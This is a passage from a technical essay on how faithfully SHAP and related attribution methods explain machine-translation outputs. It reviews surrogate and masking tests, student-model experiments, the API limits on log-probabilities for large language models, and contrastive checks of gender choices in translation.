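The right-hand column shows how uncertain the original translation model was when it predicted its own token from the same two words. It was at least about ten times as uncertain as the surrogate. Part of that gap is expected, because the surrogate had trained on exactly this task. But the original model also ranked the explanation methods unreliably. In random samples of a Chinese–English test set, its ranking stayed the same only 53% to 75% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the trained surrogates. On two of the larger datasets, it also ranked attention above the size of the gradient, while the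 surrogate ranked them in the opposite order. Most of the masked sentences in SHAP's computation keep more than two words, but these results are evidence from real translation models that output on badly damaged sentences is a poor guide to which words matter.

A surrogate can score well even if the explanation is unfaithful. In English, "have" often signals a plural subject, so a surrogate could learn to predict "Los" from "have" even if the original model never used "have". Words that carry information about the output can raise the score even if the model got that information elsewhere.

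### Hiding the important words

He et al. tested which source words translation quality depended on. They scored the source words with integrated gradients, summed each word's scores over the whole translation, and replaced the vectors of the five top-scoring words with zeros. BLEU for Chinese–English fell by 55% with a transformer and by 64% with a recurrent network. For the transformer, zeroing these words lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than zeroing five random words, and by about 1 point more than zeroing the words that attention ranked highest.

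Integrated gradients still beat attention when the researchers deleted the words or replaced them with others, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from the test using zero vectors, which were also its baseline.

They also measured each word's importance by hiding it alone and recording the change in BLEU. This was better than integrated gradients at finding the word that did the most damage when hidden alone, but worse when they hid two or more words together. Hiding words one at a time had the same weakness in the two-token game.

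The researchers also tested the scores on unaltered sentences. Annotators read 500 Chinese sentences with their English translations and found 553 source words, in 178 of the sentences, that the model had failed to translate properly. A word that left little trace in the output should have a low score, so the researchers flagged the lowest-scoring 15% of words and compared them with the annotators' list.

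| Method | F1 score for finding under-translated words |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 |
| Hiding one word at a time | 0.192 |
| Attention | 0.119 |

None of these would make a good error detector. Still, integrated gradients is a close relative of GradientSHAP, and here it clearly beat attention.

Punctuation was surprisingly important in English–Japanese translation, which a word-alignment test would have counted as a fault. It made up 9.6% of the source tokens but received 12.0% of the importance. He and colleagues suspect that punctuation helps the model divide a sentence into groups before reordering it for Japanese. This probably doesn't explain why a comma counted so heavily against "elección" in SHAP's Spanish demonstration, because in English–French, which is a closer comparison, punctuation received slightly less importance than its share of the tokens.

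Both studies are dated because they used models trained for a single language pair in 2019 and 2020. Their testing methods remain more useful than their numerical results.

### Teaching a student with the scores

Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. In their experiment, another translation model makes the prediction.

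1. An existing translation model, the teacher, receives a source sentence and its human translation. An explanation method scores every source token for every target token, which produces a grid of numbers.
2. The researchers rescale each target token's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. They train a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs. The grid changes the student's attention, for example by multiplying the numbers that decide how strongly one token draws on another.
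4. On test sentences, the student receives the source and the grid and has to produce the translation.

The teachers were Marian, a family of small models for single language pairs, and mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million parameters. All translations were into English. The table shows how many BLEU points each method's grids added when the researchers multiplied the student's attention by them, which was generally the best way to combine the two.

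| Method | Marian, German | Marian, French | Marian, Arabic | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BLEU without a grid* | *25.8* | *27.0* | *40.7* | *26.1* | *27.1* | *40.7* |
| Value zeroing | +19.9 | +27.1 | +27.9 | +25.3 | +35.9 | +33.7 |
| Attention | +20.0 | +28.8 | +25.6 | +12.9 | +32.6 | +32.7 |
| Layer gradient times activation | +11.8 | +15.1 | +16.7 | +6.2 | +15.8 | +18.9 |
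| Integrated gradients | +9.6 | +13.1 | +13.4 | +2.7 | +10.4 | +12.8 |
| GradientSHAP | +3.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 | −1.2 | +5.6 | +7.6 |

Value zeroing removes the content that one token passes to other tokens through attention and measures how much those tokens' internal vectors change. Saliency, gradient times input, and DeepLIFT, the three methods missing from the table, all did about as well as integrated gradients.

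GradientSHAP ranked last in every column. Still, its grids of scores from the Marian teachers must have contained some useful information, because students given grids of random numbers did 2.1 to 2.9 points worse than students given no grid.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the Marian teachers' own translations in place of the human ones. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the student has to reproduce the teacher's output. For German–English, the student scored 54.6 without a grid, 59.7 with GradientSHAP and 75.4 with attention. GradientSHAP again ranked last among the methods for all three languages.

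### Did the grids give away the answer?

The teacher's scores come from the same translation that the student has to produce. Each column of the grid corresponds to one word of that translation and indicates which source words go with it. A student that learns to read the grid can therefore infer the translation's word order, and perhaps more. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and say that the BLEU scores are useful only for comparing methods. With the value-zeroing grids from mBART, the French–English student reached a BLEU of 63.0, which is much higher than good translation systems usually score against a single human translation.

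The leak is a bigger problem if it helps some methods more than others, and it probably favours those whose grids look most like a word alignment. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, contains good evidence of this. They ran a simpler version of the experiment with three explanation methods, and also made grids that explain no model. To make these, they labelled each word's part of speech with a tagging program, then put a 1 wherever a source word and a target word had the same label and a 0 everywhere else.

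| Grid | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Saliency | 30.0 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Attention | 40.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 38.7 |
| Value zeroing | 40.0 | 38.4 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Matching parts of speech | 43.5 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

For two of the four language pairs, grids that matched nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs helped the student more than any explanation of the teacher did. The comparison is slightly uneven because the explanation grids kept only the best match in each row, while the part-of-speech grids could contain many. But it shows that a grid that isn't an explanation can still add over 14 BLEU points.

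The results with mBART's attention support the same conclusion. For every target word, mBART gave high weights to the last source token, which few people would accept as an explanation of every word in a translation. Yet multiplying in these attention grids added 32.6 points for French–English, apparently because the small weights on the other tokens were enough to guide the student.

### Other reasons for last place

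The results also depend on where the grid goes in the student. The main results come from putting it into the encoder's self-attention, which normally relates source tokens to one another and doesn't involve target tokens. The researchers also tried cross-attention, where the decoder looks up the source and where a grid of source and target tokens would seem to belong, but most of the grids made the translations worse there. When they *added* the Marian grids to cross-attention for German–English, the student's score fell by 3.4 points with GradientSHAP and by 8.9 with attention. That was the largest drop of any method, although the same attention grids had been joint best in the encoder. The researchers suspect that the student's output diverges from the reference translation as it is generated, so the grid's columns no longer match its words.

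To find out why some grids helped more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each method's grids from the sentence pairs. The better it recovered the top three source tokens for each target token, the more that method had helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 for the Marian grids. Students therefore gained most from grids that a transformer can easily learn to reproduce. This property is useful for teaching, but a faithful explanation may not have it. For example, if a teacher's choice of words occasionally depended on a comma, the faithful grid would be irregular and hard to learn.

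GradientSHAP may be hard to imitate simply because its scores are noisy. It relies on random sampling, so its scores vary from run to run unless it averages over many samples. Integrated gradients, which follows a fixed path, did better in all six rankings. I expect random noise accounts for at least some of that difference, although the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

The scores given to the student were also no longer SHAP scores in the usual sense. A gradient method gives each token a vector of numbers, and the token's GradientSHAP score is their sum. The researchers instead used the vector's length, which is never negative. A token with the entries 3 and −3 has a score of 0 and a length of 4.2, while a token with the entries 1 and 1 has a score of 2 and a length of 1.4, so the second token ranks higher by score but lower by length.

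The rescaling then removes differences between target words in the size of their scores. In SHAP's Spanish demonstration, the strongest score for "es" was −0.17 and the strongest for "rápidamente" was 12.24. Dropping the signs and rescaling would turn both into 1. A student couldn't learn from these scores that the source mattered far more for "rápidamente" than for "es", where it hardly mattered.

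GradientSHAP might not have done better with its signs intact. When the researchers averaged the entries, which keeps the signs, the students did worse. Li and colleagues also got by far their worst result from a gradient method that kept the signs.

Layer gradient times activation, which placed third, uses the same formula as gradient times input but applies it to the encoder's last layer instead of the input. That change alone raised the gain for Marian's German–English grids from 7.9 points to 11.8. Nobody tried GradientSHAP at the last layer, so some of its deficit may come from where the researchers applied it.

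These results all concern GradientSHAP, which never hides a word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out LIME and most other methods that alter the input because they would have taken too long. The SHAP library's default would also have been too slow, since it runs the model up to 500 times per sentence, and 220,000 training sentences would need as many as 110 million runs for each teacher and language pair. GradientSHAP's last place is therefore almost no evidence about the scores that a developer gets from the library's default for "Los".

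The results of the older tests also conflict with this ranking. He et al. found that integrated gradients did better than attention, and Li et al. found the same for the size of the gradient, but the students learned far more from attention than from either. The models and the methods of extracting attention scores differed, but the most likely reason for the conflict is that the experiments measured different things: damage to the translation, information about the next token, and usefulness for training. GradientSHAP's results are a good reason not to use it for aligning words or training students, but only weak evidence that it misdescribes the teacher.

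### Explaining the scorer instead of the translator

Some research that combines SHAP with machine translation explains the neural network that developers often use to rate translations, rather than the model that produced them. Eval4NLP 2021, a shared task on explaining such ratings, included SHAP as a baseline. SHAP's scores show which words affected the rating, whether the translator is a machine or a human. If a system translates "coach", meaning a bus, as "Trainer" (German for a sports coach), a high score for "Trainer" may explain why the rating was low, but not why the system chose the word.

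Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, did similar work without SHAP. They applied explanation methods to COMET and UniTE, two models that rate translations, and checked whether the words the methods scored highest in each translation were the ones human experts had marked as errors. The best method had an average AUC of 0.69, where guessing would get 0.5.

Rei and colleagues also inserted serious errors into correct translations. The explanations of COMET's ratings identified invented content fairly well but did poorly on negations, names and numbers. The researchers think this is because COMET itself fails to detect such errors, which agrees with other studies of COMET. But this result alone could equally mean that COMET detected the errors and the explanation method missed them, and human error marks can't show which is true.

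## What changes when the translator is a large language model behind an interface?

Companies that offer large language models through an interface often return only text, without the token probabilities SHAP needs. Computing Shapley values then requires replacing the log odds with a number computed from the text, usually the similarity between a new translation and the original translation. The Shapley formula stays the same, but the scores explain that similarity rather than the model's choice of a word.

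The restriction comes from the interface. Anyone who runs a large language model on their own hardware can score a fixed translation by teacher forcing, as with the smaller models.

### Which probabilities can a customer get?

To explain "Los", SHAP has to send the model a masked sentence and find out how probable "Los" still is. Every interface accepts a masked sentence, because it is just another prompt, but few of the newest models return that probability.

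Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude. Its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, covers current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and lists the request for log-probabilities as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a practitioner's blog post, also says that Claude provides no log-probabilities.

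Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025) announced them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return any. The reply was that this was intended for all 3.X models.

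OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still documents log-probabilities but warns that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A post in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them, although GPT-5.1 did return some. GPT-6 Astra probably returns none, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists no setting that turns its reasoning off.

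Even when a model supports the feature, the interface returns only some of the probabilities SHAP needs. It reports them for the tokens the model has just written, plus at most 20 alternatives at each position. If masking the source makes the model start with "El" instead of "Los", the next probabilities are for words after "El", but SHAP needs those for words after "Los". The original token can also fall outside the top 20. In SHAP's GPT-2 example, "cave" had a probability of about 0.0000035 with the prompt hidden, which is almost certainly too low to be listed. The analyst would then know only that its log odds were below those of the last token listed.

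If a model returns only text, the blog post suggests recording whether the most likely token stays the same as a fallback. This misses any change too small to alter the output.

### Translating again and comparing

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, describe a fuller substitute. Applied to translation, it would work like this:

1. The language model translates the complete source, and the program keeps that translation, y.
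2. The program removes some of the source words and has the model translate what remains, which gives a new translation, y_S.
3. A separate embedding model, E, turns each translation into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. The value of the visible words S is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$v(S)=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y_S)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y_S)\rVert}$$

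5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 with other words removed, the program applies the Shapley formula.

Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of symptoms rather than text to translate. They asked which disease the patient probably had and treated each symptom as a player. They note that TokenSHAP, a 2024 method that scores individual tokens by randomly sampling token combinations, uses the same similarity measure.

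This approach has one advantage over the SHAP library's default, which uses teacher forcing. Because the model writes a new translation each time, the result includes the source's influence through earlier translated words, which teacher forcing leaves out.

### When one decisive word changes

Similarity is a poor substitute when the most important word in a sentence has little effect on the wording of the translation. Suppose a model translates "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" as "No tome este medicamento con alcohol". Hiding "not" might produce the opposite advice in almost the same words.

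In the table, "not" and "medicine" are the only players, and the translations are invented. To make the arithmetic easy to check, similarity here is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths. This is the cosine similarity of two lists, each recording which words occur in one of the sentences.

| Visible players | New translation | Similarity to the original | Does it keep "No"? |
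|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Tome esto con alcohol | 0.61 | 0 |
| "not" | No tome esto con alcohol | 0.73 | 1 |
| "medicine" | Tome este medicamento con alcohol | 0.91 | 0 |
| Both | No tome este medicamento con alcohol | 1.00 | 1 |
| **Score of "not"** | | **0.10** | **1** |
| **Score of "medicine"** | | **0.29** | **0** |

"Medicine" matters almost three times as much as "not" when measured by similarity, but "not" alone decides whether the Spanish warns against alcohol or recommends it. Both columns contain exact Shapley values, and the similarity column correctly shows how much each word contributes to similarity.

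A good embedding model might detect the negation better than word overlap does, but it would still combine every difference between the sentences into one number. That number might barely change if "Agotado" replaced "Agotada", although that one letter changes the gender of the person described.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to turn output text into a number. Its framework, MExGen, can use embedding similarity, a word-by-word comparison called BERTScore, or a second model's estimate of whether the original text implies the new one. That estimate should fall when a "No" is lost, since a warning against alcohol doesn't imply a recommendation to drink it.

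In tests on summarization and question answering, the text-only measures gave explanations close to those from the model's own log-probabilities for some models and tasks. A summary can lose a detail and still be reasonable, so I wouldn't expect the agreement to carry over to negations and pronouns in translation. Human raters also perceived some measures as more faithful than others, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

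An analyst who cares about one word can avoid the problem by scoring that word, as in the last column of the table. If the analyst collects several translations of each masked source, the value becomes the proportion that keep "No". This is a much better target than similarity for explaining a particular choice.

### Borrowing another model's log odds

When a model returns only text, the developer supplies the SHAP library with a second model, the "similarity model", to approximate the log odds, according to SHAP's page on teacher forcing.

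The approximation is loose because the second model never receives the English source. The language model translates the masked source, and the library then gives this new translation to the second model as input and measures the probability that it would output the original translation. For the medicine example, the second model would receive "Tome este medicamento con alcohol" and score "No tome este medicamento con alcohol". The log odds therefore describe how likely the second model is to turn the new Spanish sentence into the original one. If a developer supplied an English–Spanish model, it would receive Spanish input although it was trained to translate from English.

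MExGen includes a measure based on this part of the library. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say they needed significant investigation to work out how the library handles such models.

The result at least has a separate row for each target token. If "No" is missing from the new translation, a second model that tends to copy its input should give "No" a low probability, so the omission would show up in the right row. But the second model also receives the fixed target prefix, so it would again give "es" a probability near 1 after "Los transformador", whatever the source.

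In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead train a replacement for the language model. The replacement learns to distinguish real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones, then guides a small network that marks the prompt sentences most relevant to part of a response. Once trained, the small network needs no further calls to the language model. They call the result observational, not causal. The method scores whole sentences, so it couldn't identify which word of a one-sentence source led to "Los".

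### The same prompt, a different translation

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same masked sentence can produce different translations. The value v(S) then changes from one call to the next.

Naudot and colleagues work out how this affects the Shapley conditions. Efficiency fails because it depends on values cancelling when the scores are added. In the two-token game from the first section, v({A}) raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. Suppose the program computes this value twice and gets 2 the first time and 1 the second. If it uses the 2 for A and the 1 for B, their scores are 4.5 and 2, which add up to 6.5 instead of the total change of 6.

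| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new output for every use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, stored outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Hiding one part at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

The method in the second row restores efficiency by generating one output for each masked prompt and reusing it. In the example, if the stored value is 2, A scores 4.5 and B scores 1.5, for a total of 6. But the true scores are 4 and 2, so storing the output moves some of the error onto B without removing it. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored outputs can make the model seem less random than it is.

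The "yes" for null players is also weaker than it looks. A word is guaranteed a score of zero if adding it never changes the *measured* value, but with random outputs the value usually changes a little even when the model ignores the word. Suppose the similarity varies from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a two-word game, an ignored word's score then also has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is half of what "not" scored in the medicine example. Averaging 25 translations per masked prompt would reduce that standard deviation to 0.01, but 500 masked prompts would then take 12,500 translations.

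Another error comes from comparing the original translation with itself. That similarity is always 1, while new translations of the same complete source might average only 0.97. The Shapley formula would divide the extra 0.03 equally among the source words, including words that have no effect on the translation. Translating the complete source again, as many times as each masked version, avoids this error.

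Naudot and colleagues compared faster methods with full Shapley values for prompts of 4 to 10 symptoms. Using stored outputs gave the most stable agreement, while agreement fluctuated noticeably when they hid one symptom at a time. Perfect agreement wasn't possible because the full Shapley values were themselves computed from random outputs.

They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to a low 0.2. Some current models don't accept a temperature that low. According to Anthropic's compatibility page, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature below 1, and the compatibility layer ignores the seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. A post in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes a similar temperature error from OpenAI's interface. OpenAI lists its seed setting as deprecated and doesn't guarantee identical results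 with it.

Running a model locally removes most, but not all, of this noise. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that log-probabilities can differ slightly between identical runs on graphics processors because the order of parallel additions affects the rounding.

### Which parts of the prompt count as players?

Besides the source sentence, a prompt to a language model may include an instruction, example translations, a glossary and earlier parts of the document, any of which can affect the output.

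A prompt might contain the instruction "Translate into Spanish" and a source text. If the model needs both to produce the translation, and each counts as one player, each gets half the credit. If the instruction always stays visible, the source gets all of it. Both choices are valid, but the source's scores aren't comparable between them. MExGen lets users exclude parts of the prompt from scoring, which makes sense when nobody doubts that the model followed the instruction, but less sense when the instruction asks for formal Spanish and the question is why the model wrote "tome" and not the informal "tomes".

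Earlier context can matter just as much. In Spanish, "It is broken" could become "Está roto" or "Está rota". If the previous sentence was about a table, "rota" fits because "mesa" (table) is feminine. An explanation that scores only the words of the current sentence cannot show the effect of "table".

SHAP is harder to apply when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose a model drafts "Los transformadores" in its reasoning and then copies the draft into its answer. If the reasoning is held fixed, masking "Transformers" in the source would probably change little, just as the fixed prefix left "es" with scores near zero. Letting the model reason again for every masked prompt would include the source's influence on the draft, but it would take more compute and add more randomness.

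Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning steps as players. That requires the actual text of the reasoning, which Anthropic's compatibility layer doesn't return. Anthropic's native interface can return a summary, but hiding a sentence of the summary doesn't show what the original step contributed.

### Translations the model already knows

A large language model may have seen a famous sentence and its published translation during training. Given "In the beginning ... created the ... and the earth", it could probably still write "En el principio creó Dios los cielos y la tierra". Hiding "God" and "heavens" would then change nothing, although a reader would match them to "Dios" and "cielos". The Shapley formula would give most of the credit to whichever words were enough for the model to recognise the verse.

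Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this problem with question answering. They trained three language models further on a set of cybersecurity documents and gave the models multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents the models hadn't been trained on. They used four attribution methods to score the passages before and after the extra training.

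The rankings changed a lot, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. Scores generally fell after the training for the three methods that use the response's log-probability. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label each passage as already known or new. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has learned its content. I think this is a different requirement from faithfulness. Training changes the model, and if the new model would give the same answer without the passage, a low score is correct because the output doesn't depend on the passage. The low score misleads only people who take it to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer. For the same reason, a score of zero for "heavens"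 wouldn't make "cielos" a bad translation.

The labelling result is a more serious limitation because a low score doesn't show whether a word is irrelevant or would only contribute information the model already had.

### What the 2026 comparisons measured

Trinh and colleagues also tested the four methods on ordinary question answering and summarization. The first column of results shows how well each method's scores predicted the effects of removing parts of the context, where 1 is the best possible result. All the ranges cover three models, and those in the first column also cover three datasets.

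| Method | Prediction of removals | Agreement of rankings before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77–0.97 | 0.39–0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.75–0.94 | 0.34–0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.64–0.82 | 0.34–0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.11–0.56 | 0.42–0.46 |

TokenShapley did worst at predicting the effects of removing text, but this is weak evidence against SHAP. TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar internal states, whereas SHAP hides text and measures the output. ContextCite also had an advantage because it fits a linear model to the effects of random removals, which is very close to what the test measures.

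Shilpika and colleagues did include GradientSHAP, along with LIME and three other methods. They compared all five with a new score that never leaves a gap in the prompt:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_{w}P(w\mid p_{-i})\,P(r\mid p_{i\to w})}$$

Here p is the prompt, r is the fixed response, and p₋ᵢ is the prompt without its token i. The sum covers every token w in the vocabulary as a replacement for token i, weighted by how well w fits the rest of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, scoring one prompt token means trying 50,000 prompts. On four faithfulness measures, the new score was better than the other methods or close to them in most cases. But the test used only seven prompts, for continuing stories and answering questions, and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

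Neither of these comparisons included translation, nor did Huang and Chan's. *ICE* (2026) used machine translation only to turn 200 English film-review sentences into French and German test data. Its results still suggest that language affects faithfulness. Gradient scores for GPT-2 reached 66% on its faithfulness measure in Hindi but 15.8% in French, which *ICE* classes as "antifaithful". The choice of replacement text also mattered. When the test filled gaps with retrieved text, Llama 3.1's scores fell to 35.1% in Hindi and 37.3% in Chinese.

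Nourbakhsh and colleagues did compare attribution methods on translation in 2026, but on encoder–decoder models whose internals they could read.

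## How can one particular explanation be checked?

The most direct way to check a single SHAP explanation is to use it to predict how the model will translate slightly different English sentences, and then translate those sentences. For example, in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" means the doctor, so a Spanish translation should begin "La doctora". Suppose a model writes "El doctor" instead, and in SHAP's row for "El", "doctor" has the highest score and "her" has a score near zero. The obvious reading is that the model chose the masculine because of the word "doctor" and ignored the pronoun.

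*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019) has nearly the same example, with "el doctor" in the Spanish translation. The paper introduced WinoMT, a test set of 3,888 English sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a particular job. Most later work on gender in translation uses WinoMT.

### What should happen if the reading is right?

| Change to the English | Supports the reading | Counts against it |
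|---|---|---|
| "doctor" becomes "librarian", "secretary", "engineer" and so on | The gender varies with the profession | Almost every profession is masculine |
| "her" becomes "him" | "El" is about as likely as before | "El" becomes much more likely |
| "The doctor put down her coffee and asked the nurse to help her" | Still "El doctor" | "La doctora" |
| "nurse" becomes "porter" | Still "El doctor" | "La doctora" |

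Swapping the noun separates the effect of "doctor" from a general preference for masculine forms. Some nouns, such as "person", are poor replacements. "La persona" is feminine in Spanish whatever the person's gender, so the article would change for a grammatical reason unrelated to doctors.

A test that changes "her" to "him" needs to compare the model's probabilities as well as its translations. The model will probably produce "El doctor" for "him" whether or not it uses the pronoun, because the masculine is then correct. If the probability of "El" rises from 0.55 to 0.95, in an invented example, "her" counted against the masculine, but not enough to change the article.

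Replacing the nurse with a porter tests another possibility, that the model used "her" but took it to refer to the nurse. If the feminine form appears after this change, the model probably didn't ignore the pronoun.

An added adjective can test whether a model relies on stereotypes. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* put "pretty" in front of "doctor", and includes a case where a stereotypically female adjective led Google Translate to the right gender. If adding "pretty" produces "La doctora" and adding a second pronoun doesn't, the model is relying more on associations than on grammar.

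After each edit, the model should translate the sentence again with the same decoding settings, and the reader should compare the whole translations, because related errors can appear in more than one word. In a German example from *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020), a model used the masculine "den Entwickler" for a female developer and then translated an unambiguous "she" as "er" ("he").

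### The same edits on a large scale

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, turned the pronoun swap into a measure. They took pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun, translated them into Italian, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got the profession's gender right both times. All three models they tested correctly translated "librarian" as "la bibliotecaria" with "she" and "il bibliotecario" with "he", but none ever made "mechanic" feminine.

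*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) added three decoder-only models. TowerBase is Llama 2 further trained on text that includes translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase further trained on translation instructions.

| Model | Correct gender, single sentences | Correct in both halves of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% |
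| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% |

The gap between the columns means that models often get the gender right without using the pronoun, so a correct "il meccanico" for a sentence with "he" is no evidence that "he" affected the translation.

The researchers also replaced the pronouns with "they", which left no grammatical clue to gender. Where their software could detect a gender in the translation, Llama 2 and TowerBase made about 85% of the professions masculine, and TowerInstruct made 75% masculine. So before anyone attributes the masculine form in "El doctor" to the word "doctor", they should rule out that the model would have used the masculine for almost any profession.

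### Why "El" and not "La"?

SHAP's row for "El" compares the real source with a blank one, but the reader wants to compare "El" with "La". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three attribution methods to questions of this kind. The simplest of them removes one token at a time:

$$S^*(x_i)=\bigl[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_t\mid x_{\neg i})\bigr]-\bigl[q(y_f\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

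y_t is the token the model wrote, y_f is the alternative, q is the model's score for a token, and x_¬i is the input without token i. The first bracket is how much token i raised the score for "El", and the second is how much it raised the score for "La".

The Shapley version uses v(S) = log p("El") − log p("La"), with only the words in S visible. Because Shapley values are linear, each word's contrastive score is its score for log p("El") minus its score for log p("La"). Subtracting two rows of the library's log odds gives a different quantity. The table shows an example with invented numbers, in which only "doctor" and "her" are players and the rest of the sentence stays visible.

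| Visible words | log p("El") | log p("La") | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 |
| "doctor" only | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| "her" only | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| **Score of "doctor"** | **2.5** | **2.0** | **0.5** |
| **Score of "her"** | **0** | **0.5** | **−0.5** |

"Doctor" scores 2.5 for "El" mainly because it makes the model more likely to start with an article and a noun, which helps "La" almost as much. Subtracting the score for "La" removes that shared part and leaves 0.5. The same subtraction gives "her" a score of −0.5, so it counts against the masculine even though it looked irrelevant in the row for "El".

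The two scores cancel, so the difference is 1.0 whether both words are hidden or both are visible. This imaginary model writes "El" because it already preferred the masculine without either word. That preference is in the base value, so a reader who looks only at the coloured words will miss it. The noun swap would reveal it, because the model would translate nearly every profession as masculine.

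Yin and Neubig give the example prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation mixes the reasons for this choice together and mostly highlights "from", since a word ending in "-ing" has to follow it. An explanation of why GPT-2 chose "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and an explanation of why it chose "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop".

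One experiment tested whether explanations help people predict GPT-2's choice between two words. Ten graduate students made 4,000 predictions in total. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with a contrastive one. The gain from adding the contrast is statistically significant but small.

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) found that contrastive and ordinary explanations largely agreed on four text-classification datasets, and were equally good at matching the words that people had marked. These results probably don't carry over to translation. With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so naming the alternative adds little. But a translation model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and a word like "doctor" can support many of them at once.

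### Do people notice the same words?

*What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, December 2025) applied contrastive explanations to gender in real translations. It used 60 natural English sentences that leave a person's gender open, such as one about a "business writer". OPUS-MT, a small encoder–decoder model, translated them into German and made the person masculine in 88.3% of them. In 33.3% of the sentences, a majority of human readers took the person to be a woman.

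For each sentence, the researchers wrote a second German version with the opposite gender. They found the first token where the two versions differ, often "der" versus "die", and scored how much each English word favoured the model's choice. They rescaled the scores to add up to 1, then removed the word for the person, articles, punctuation and the end-of-sentence token.

There is no agreed threshold for how high a word's score must be to matter, so they tried four rules for selecting words. They compared the selected words with those that 20 annotators had marked as affecting their own impression of the person's gender.

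| Rule for selecting words | Best setting | Selected words that annotators had also marked |
|---|---|---|
| Top percentage of the words | 5% | 81.67% |
| Single top word | – | 81.67% |
| Minimum score | 0.06 | 78.72% |
| Top words that together hold a share of the total score | 20% | 83.33% |

The 83% overlap depends on a lenient rule that counted a word as a match if just one of the 20 annotators had marked it. When the researchers required two annotators, the best overlap fell to 68.33%. Agreement among the annotators was only fair (a kappa of 0.364, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The study also has no comparison with randomly chosen words, which would show how much overlap to expect simply because the annotators together marked so many words. Each "best setting" is the one that gave the highest overlap on these same 60 sentences.

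As with word alignments, even a perfect overlap would show only that an explanation is plausible, and Hackenbuchner and colleagues don't claim that their explanations are faithful. Some unmatched words were numbers or contained an apostrophe that the model hadn't recognised, and these may still have affected OPUS-MT's output.

The study can't settle the doctor case either, because the researchers removed the word for the person, which would be "doctor" here, before ranking the other words.

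Editing the source sentence could easily test these results. In one sentence, a "scotch maker" wants to engage with a "consumer", and "scotch" has the highest score of any word for the consumer's gender, at 0.079. If that score is right, changing "scotch" to "perfume" might make a feminine translation of "consumer" more likely. But 0.079 is such a small share of the total that the edit might well not change the translation.

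### When the scores led to a better prompt

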